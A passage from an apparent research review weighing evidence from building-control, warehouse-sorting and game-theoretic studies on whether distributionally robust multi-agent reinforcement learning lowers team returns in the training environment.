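In a more favourable version of the explanation, an agent with a shorter horizon relies less on what its unseen teammates will do later. Errors about teammates add up over time, so a smaller discount factor would reduce them, which could be an advantage in teams. But a single controller that could read every temperature would still face unpredictable weather and have no clock or forecast, so a shorter horizon would help it for the same reason. The building results don't show which source of error matters more.

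Robust values can also be easier to factorise, as in the previous section's constructed example, but there is no evidence in the building results that this raised the return. If it had, we would expect VDN to gain most, because its factorisation is the most restrictive, and QTRAN to gain least. VDN did gain most in New York, but QTRAN had the largest total-variation gain in the seasonal test, which is closer to training conditions.

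The simplest way to test this explanation is to give every agent the missing zone temperatures and run the same algorithms again in the same environment. If robust training keeps or raises the return because the agents have limited views, its advantage should shrink when their views are complete, and if the advantage stays the same, it has another cause.

One can also replace the team with a single controller. According to Yeh and colleagues, the building task has a single-agent mode and a cooperative mode with one agent per room, and both accept discrete or continuous actions. Qu and colleagues used only the cooperative mode. A full test would train an ordinary and a robust version in each mode and measure all four in Tucson. Suppose robust training raised the team's score by 0.02. If it raised the single controller's score by the same amount, the gain would have nothing to do with teamwork.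 If it lowered the single controller's score by 0.02, that would be direct evidence for the contrast Qu and colleagues draw between teams and single agents.

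## Other multi-agent evidence on returns with and without a shift

Qu and colleagues base their claim about training environments on a single building task, so it should be checked against other studies of robust teams, but few of these compare robust and ordinary teams without a shift. The closest in design is the warehouse study that introduced GroupDR, the method that scored poorly in the Tucson tests.

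### Sorting packages in a warehouse

Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, simulated an Amazon warehouse in which robots carry packages to chutes. Each chute is assigned to one destination at a time, and each destination is an agent that can request more chutes. The agent observes how many chutes it has and how many are available. In the larger of two simulations, it also observes how many of its packages have been recirculated, meaning sent around again because there was no chute for them.

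The agents learn a team value with VDN. A central solver then picks the joint action with the highest team value among those that use no more chutes than are available. The agents' values depend on partial views, but the agents don't choose their actions independently, as they would in a Dec-POMDP.

The uncertainty is about which packages arrive and when. Liu and colleagues group arrival patterns and use an uncertainty set that contains every mixture of the groups. The expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' rewards, so the worst mixture is always a single group. A separate network predicts which group is worst for each state and joint action.

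In the small simulation, 20 destinations share 10 chutes and 12,000 packages arrive per episode. The arrival pattern affects only the rewards, which depend only on recirculation, so the number of recirculated packages shows directly how well each team did. The ordinary and robust teams trained for 300 episodes on the same nine groups, and the figures are averages over those groups:

| Training | Recirculated packages |
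|---|---|
| Ordinary, on all nine groups | 259 |
| Random group at each step | 187 |
| Robust, predicted worst group | 68 |
| Robust, exhaustive search for the worst group | 66 |
| Ordinary, a separate team for each group | 63 |

The robust team did much better than the ordinary team in the conditions that both had trained on. But the ordinary team was supposed to maximise the average over these groups, and it was far from its optimum, since the robust team averaged 68 and the ordinary team recirculated nearly four times as many packages. More than a third of the robust team's advantage also appears in the row with random groups, where the algorithm doesn't look for a worst case.

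The separate teams are a better baseline, because each one trained and was tested on a single group. The robust team recirculated about four more packages than they did, which is 7% more recirculation but only 0.04% of all packages. This small loss suggests that GroupDR's poor scores in Tucson were due more to its training data than to a general weakness of the method.

The large simulation has 120 destinations and 187 chutes. Recirculated packages join the queue at the next step, so here the arrival pattern changes the transitions as well as the rewards. The ordinary team trained on arrivals from the most recent of four years, and the robust team on 21 groups from all four. Five groups come from the ordinary team's training year. On those, the robust team's results differed from the ordinary team's as follows:

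| Group | Packages sorted | Recirculation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | −1.0% | −34% |
| 18 | −5.9% | −57% |
| 19 | +4.5% | −76% |
| 20 | +9.9% | −67% |
| 21 | +5.6% | −75% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the two losses to the ordinary team's specialised training and the robust team's different objective, but that doesn't explain why the robust team sorted more packages in the other three groups or cut recirculation in all five. The ordinary team had only 200 episodes of 132 steps to learn to coordinate 120 destinations, so it may again have been undertrained. The robust team may also have benefited from training on more varied arrivals. An ordinary team trained on all 21 groups would help distinguish between these explanations, but the large simulation doesn't include one.

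The results also don't show whether, or by how much, robust training lowered the return. The reward subtracts one point for each recirculated package and two for each newly assigned chute, and it doesn't count sorted packages directly. Liu and colleagues don't report how many chutes each team used, so the robust team could have reduced recirculation by using more of them.

In the paper's summary table, the robust team sorted an average of 5.6% more packages than the ordinary team over all 21 groups, while separate teams for each group sorted 9.8% more than the ordinary team. That would put the loss from robustness at roughly 4%. This estimate is unreliable, however, because the same table contains an impossible average. It gives the robust team's average cut in recirculated packages as 33.6%, but the detailed results show a cut of at least 36.7% in every group.

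### A game with a safe and a risky action

A sweep over the radius gives a cleaner comparison, because the ordinary and robust teams use the same code. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, ran one on a small game. Four agents each choose once between a safe and a risky action. The group falls into a trap with probability

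(0.6 + shift) × share of agents that take the risk

If it avoids the trap, its reward tends to be higher the more agents took the risk. The shift is zero in the training environment. The robust teams use total-variation sets, and radius zero gives a non-robust method called MAMEX. Each result comes from three seeds with 50 test episodes each:

| Training radius | Return at zero shift | Change from radius 0 | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
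|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | – | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | −0.017 (−5%) | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | −0.028 (−8%) | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | −0.030 (−8%) | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | −0.032 (−9%) | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | −0.030 (−8%) | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

The averages fit the clear trade-off that Ghosh and colleagues describe, but the differences at zero shift are too small to establish it. The table doesn't define the figure after ±. If it is the standard deviation between seeds, as in the paper's plots, the largest drop, 0.032, has a standard error of about 0.27. If it is the standard deviation between episodes, the standard error is about 0.04, which is still larger than the drop.

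The difference was larger in a longer test with 200 episodes per seed, where MAMEX scored 0.392 and the robust team at radius 0.3 scored 0.338. If the ± is the spread between episodes and that spread was similar in this test, the drop of 0.054 is almost three standard errors. That calculation treats each method's 600 episodes as independent, but they come from only three trained teams, so three more seeds would add more evidence than thousands more episodes.

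The rules of the game also give a reason to expect a loss. Ghosh and colleagues don't say how the reward levels convert into rewards, but suppose that they run evenly from 0 to 1 and that the trap pays nothing. The expected returns are then:

| Agents that take the risk | No shift | Shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 |

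Without a shift, the team does best when three agents take the risk. When it prepares for a shift of more than 0.2, two risky agents are better, which lowers the return in the training environment by 0.06. The loss jumps to this value and stays there at larger shifts, as in the one-step example from the exact theory. The measured averages are close to the row with four risky agents for MAMEX and to the row with two for the robust teams. The published spreads fit less well, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the true loss in this game is positive and that three seeds are too few to measure it.

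The game provides little evidence about agents that see only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues' theory assumes that every agent sees the full state. In the game, each agent also receives a private random signal, but the signals affect neither the trap nor the reward, so no agent lacks information that it needs.

### When each agent has its own reward

Ghosh and colleagues' theory also gives each agent its own reward and uncertainty set, although their test game seems to have a single reward level for the whole group. The general model is a robust Markov game, which Farhat and colleagues credit to earlier work, including *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The agents look for an equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its own worst-case return by changing its policy alone.

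With separate rewards, robust training can raise returns in the training environment even if every agent solves its problem exactly. Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect:

| An agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |
| Defect, worst case | 2 | −1 |

Without robustness, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so both defect and earn 1 each. If the uncertainty set includes a model in which defecting lowers the defector's reward by 2, cooperating is always better in the worst case, so both cooperate and earn 3 each in the training environment.

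In the exact theory, robust training cannot raise returns in the training environment if the non-robust policy is the best one available, as it is in a cooperative team. The theory does not rule out a gain when agents have separate rewards, because their equilibrium can be bad for everyone and pessimism may move them to a better one. So if robust agents do better than non-robust ones in such a game without a shift, that is not evidence that cooperative teams can be made robust without lowering their returns.

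Farhat and colleagues' results also suggest that robust training could lower returns more in larger groups. They prove that in some games the data needed to find a robust equilibrium online grow at least in proportion to the number of joint actions. Four agents with two actions each have 16 joint actions, and ten such agents have 1,024. Ordinary learning can avoid this growth because agents can estimate their returns from samples without learning the whole transition model. With the same amount of training data, a large team might therefore end up further from its optimum under robust training than under ordinary training. The proof concerns the hardest games and doesn't cover every kind of uncertainty set. Contamination sets, for example, can avoid the problem because they reduce to a smaller discount factor.

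Farhat and colleagues' main guarantees for their algorithm, MORNAVI, concern worst-case returns, but Ghosh and colleagues tested it on the risky game. At a training radius of 0.3, MORNAVI earned about 0.367 with no shift, which was 0.025 less than MAMEX. Ghosh and colleagues' own robust method earned 0.054 less than MAMEX at the same radius. Both robust methods prepare for the same uncertainty, so if the difference between them isn't chance, about half of the 0.054 shortfall comes from how the algorithm learns. The test used a simpler exploration bonus than the one in MORNAVI's theory, so the original algorithm might do better or worse.

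### How much depends on tuning

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the largest relevant study. Its agents have partial views and share a reward, and its 18 tasks involve robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power-grid voltage. The researchers trained teams without disturbances, changing one setting at a time and using five seeds. They then tested how well each team performed undisturbed, how well it performed under 13 kinds of disturbance, and how well it recovered from each kind, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

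Six of the disturbances affect observations, six affect actions, and only one changes the environment itself. For the last, the researchers drew 50 combinations of physical parameters, such as mass, and recorded the worst result. Teams with higher undisturbed returns also tended to do better under this shift, with correlations of at least 0.85, but these weren't statistically significant. A correlation of 0.85 would be significant at the 5% level with six or more independent data points, so these correlations must be based on very few.

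Across all the disturbances, undisturbed and disturbed returns were strongly correlated when the disturbance did little damage and less so when it did more. Under mild shifts, the easiest way to make a team more robust may therefore be to improve its ordinary training. These correlations don't measure how much robust training lowers undisturbed returns, because they come from teams that weren't trained against a worst case.

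Tuning the settings for each task raised undisturbed returns by an average of 53% and returns under disturbance by 35%. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores.

They also tried the tuned settings on ERNIE, a robust method that Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. ERNIE's undisturbed returns rose by 89% and its disturbed returns by 66%, although the researchers had chosen the settings for ordinary teams. Both versions of ERNIE are robust, so the comparison doesn't show how its robustness affects returns. But the 89% gain from tuning is about ten times the largest drop in Ghosh and colleagues' sweep. If researchers tune their robust teams more carefully than their ordinary ones, they could easily make a real loss look like a gain.

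Two of the study's other findings are relevant to Qu and colleagues' results. Smaller discount factors helped in tasks with short episodes, which fits the explanation that Qu and colleagues' contamination teams benefited from a shorter planning horizon. The researchers also found that a team's robustness can keep changing after its undisturbed return has levelled off. Two versions of a team, saved at different points in training, can therefore earn about the same return without a disturbance but differ in how well they cope with one. Choosing the more robust version then barely lowers the return in the training environment.

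The study's three algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO) learn policies by gradient ascent and don't use value factorisation, so its results on tuning may not carry over in detail to VDN, QMIX and QTRAN.

### The evidence side by side

In this table, a positive cost is a loss for the robust team. The units differ between studies, so only the signs are comparable.

| Study | Agents' view | Reward | Shift | Measured cost |
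|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, building | Partial | Shared | Climate and season | Reported as not necessarily positive, without exact figures |
| Qu and colleagues, StarCraft | Partial | Shared | Noisy observations | None given |
| Liu and colleagues, small warehouse | Partial, with a central solver | Shared | Arrivals, affecting rewards only | −191 packages against the ordinary team, +4 against separate teams |
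| Liu and colleagues, large warehouse | Partial, with a central solver | Shared | Arrivals, affecting transitions too | Between −9.9% and +5.9% of packages sorted |
| Ghosh and colleagues, radius sweep | Full in effect | Separate in theory, apparently common in the game | Higher chance of a trap | +0.017 to +0.032 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, longer test | Full in effect | As above | As above | +0.054 |
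| Farhat and colleagues' MORNAVI, same test | Full in effect | As above | As above | +0.025 |
| *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Partial | Shared | Observations, actions and physical parameters | No comparison of robust and ordinary training |

Three entries combine a shared reward, partial views and changed dynamics: the building, the large warehouse and the empirical study. Only the building and the warehouse compare robust training with ordinary training. Of these two, only the building has agents that choose their actions separately, and its change of climate is only loosely a change in dynamics.

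Neither of the two results shows a consistent loss, so the warehouse evidence gives some support to the claim about teams. The support is weak because the ordinary team had probably not finished learning in either case, and two results would be little evidence even if both were precise. If robust training lowered returns in half of all such tasks, two independent studies would both choose tasks without a loss a quarter of the time.

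The table also can't show that partial views cause the difference in results. The clearest signs of a loss come from the game in which the agents see everything they need, which fits Qu and colleagues' explanation. But that game also differs from the building and the warehouse in length, algorithms and size of shift. It has a single decision, and its risky action gives a high return only if the trap doesn't become more likely. A single agent choosing between the same two actions would face the same trade-off.
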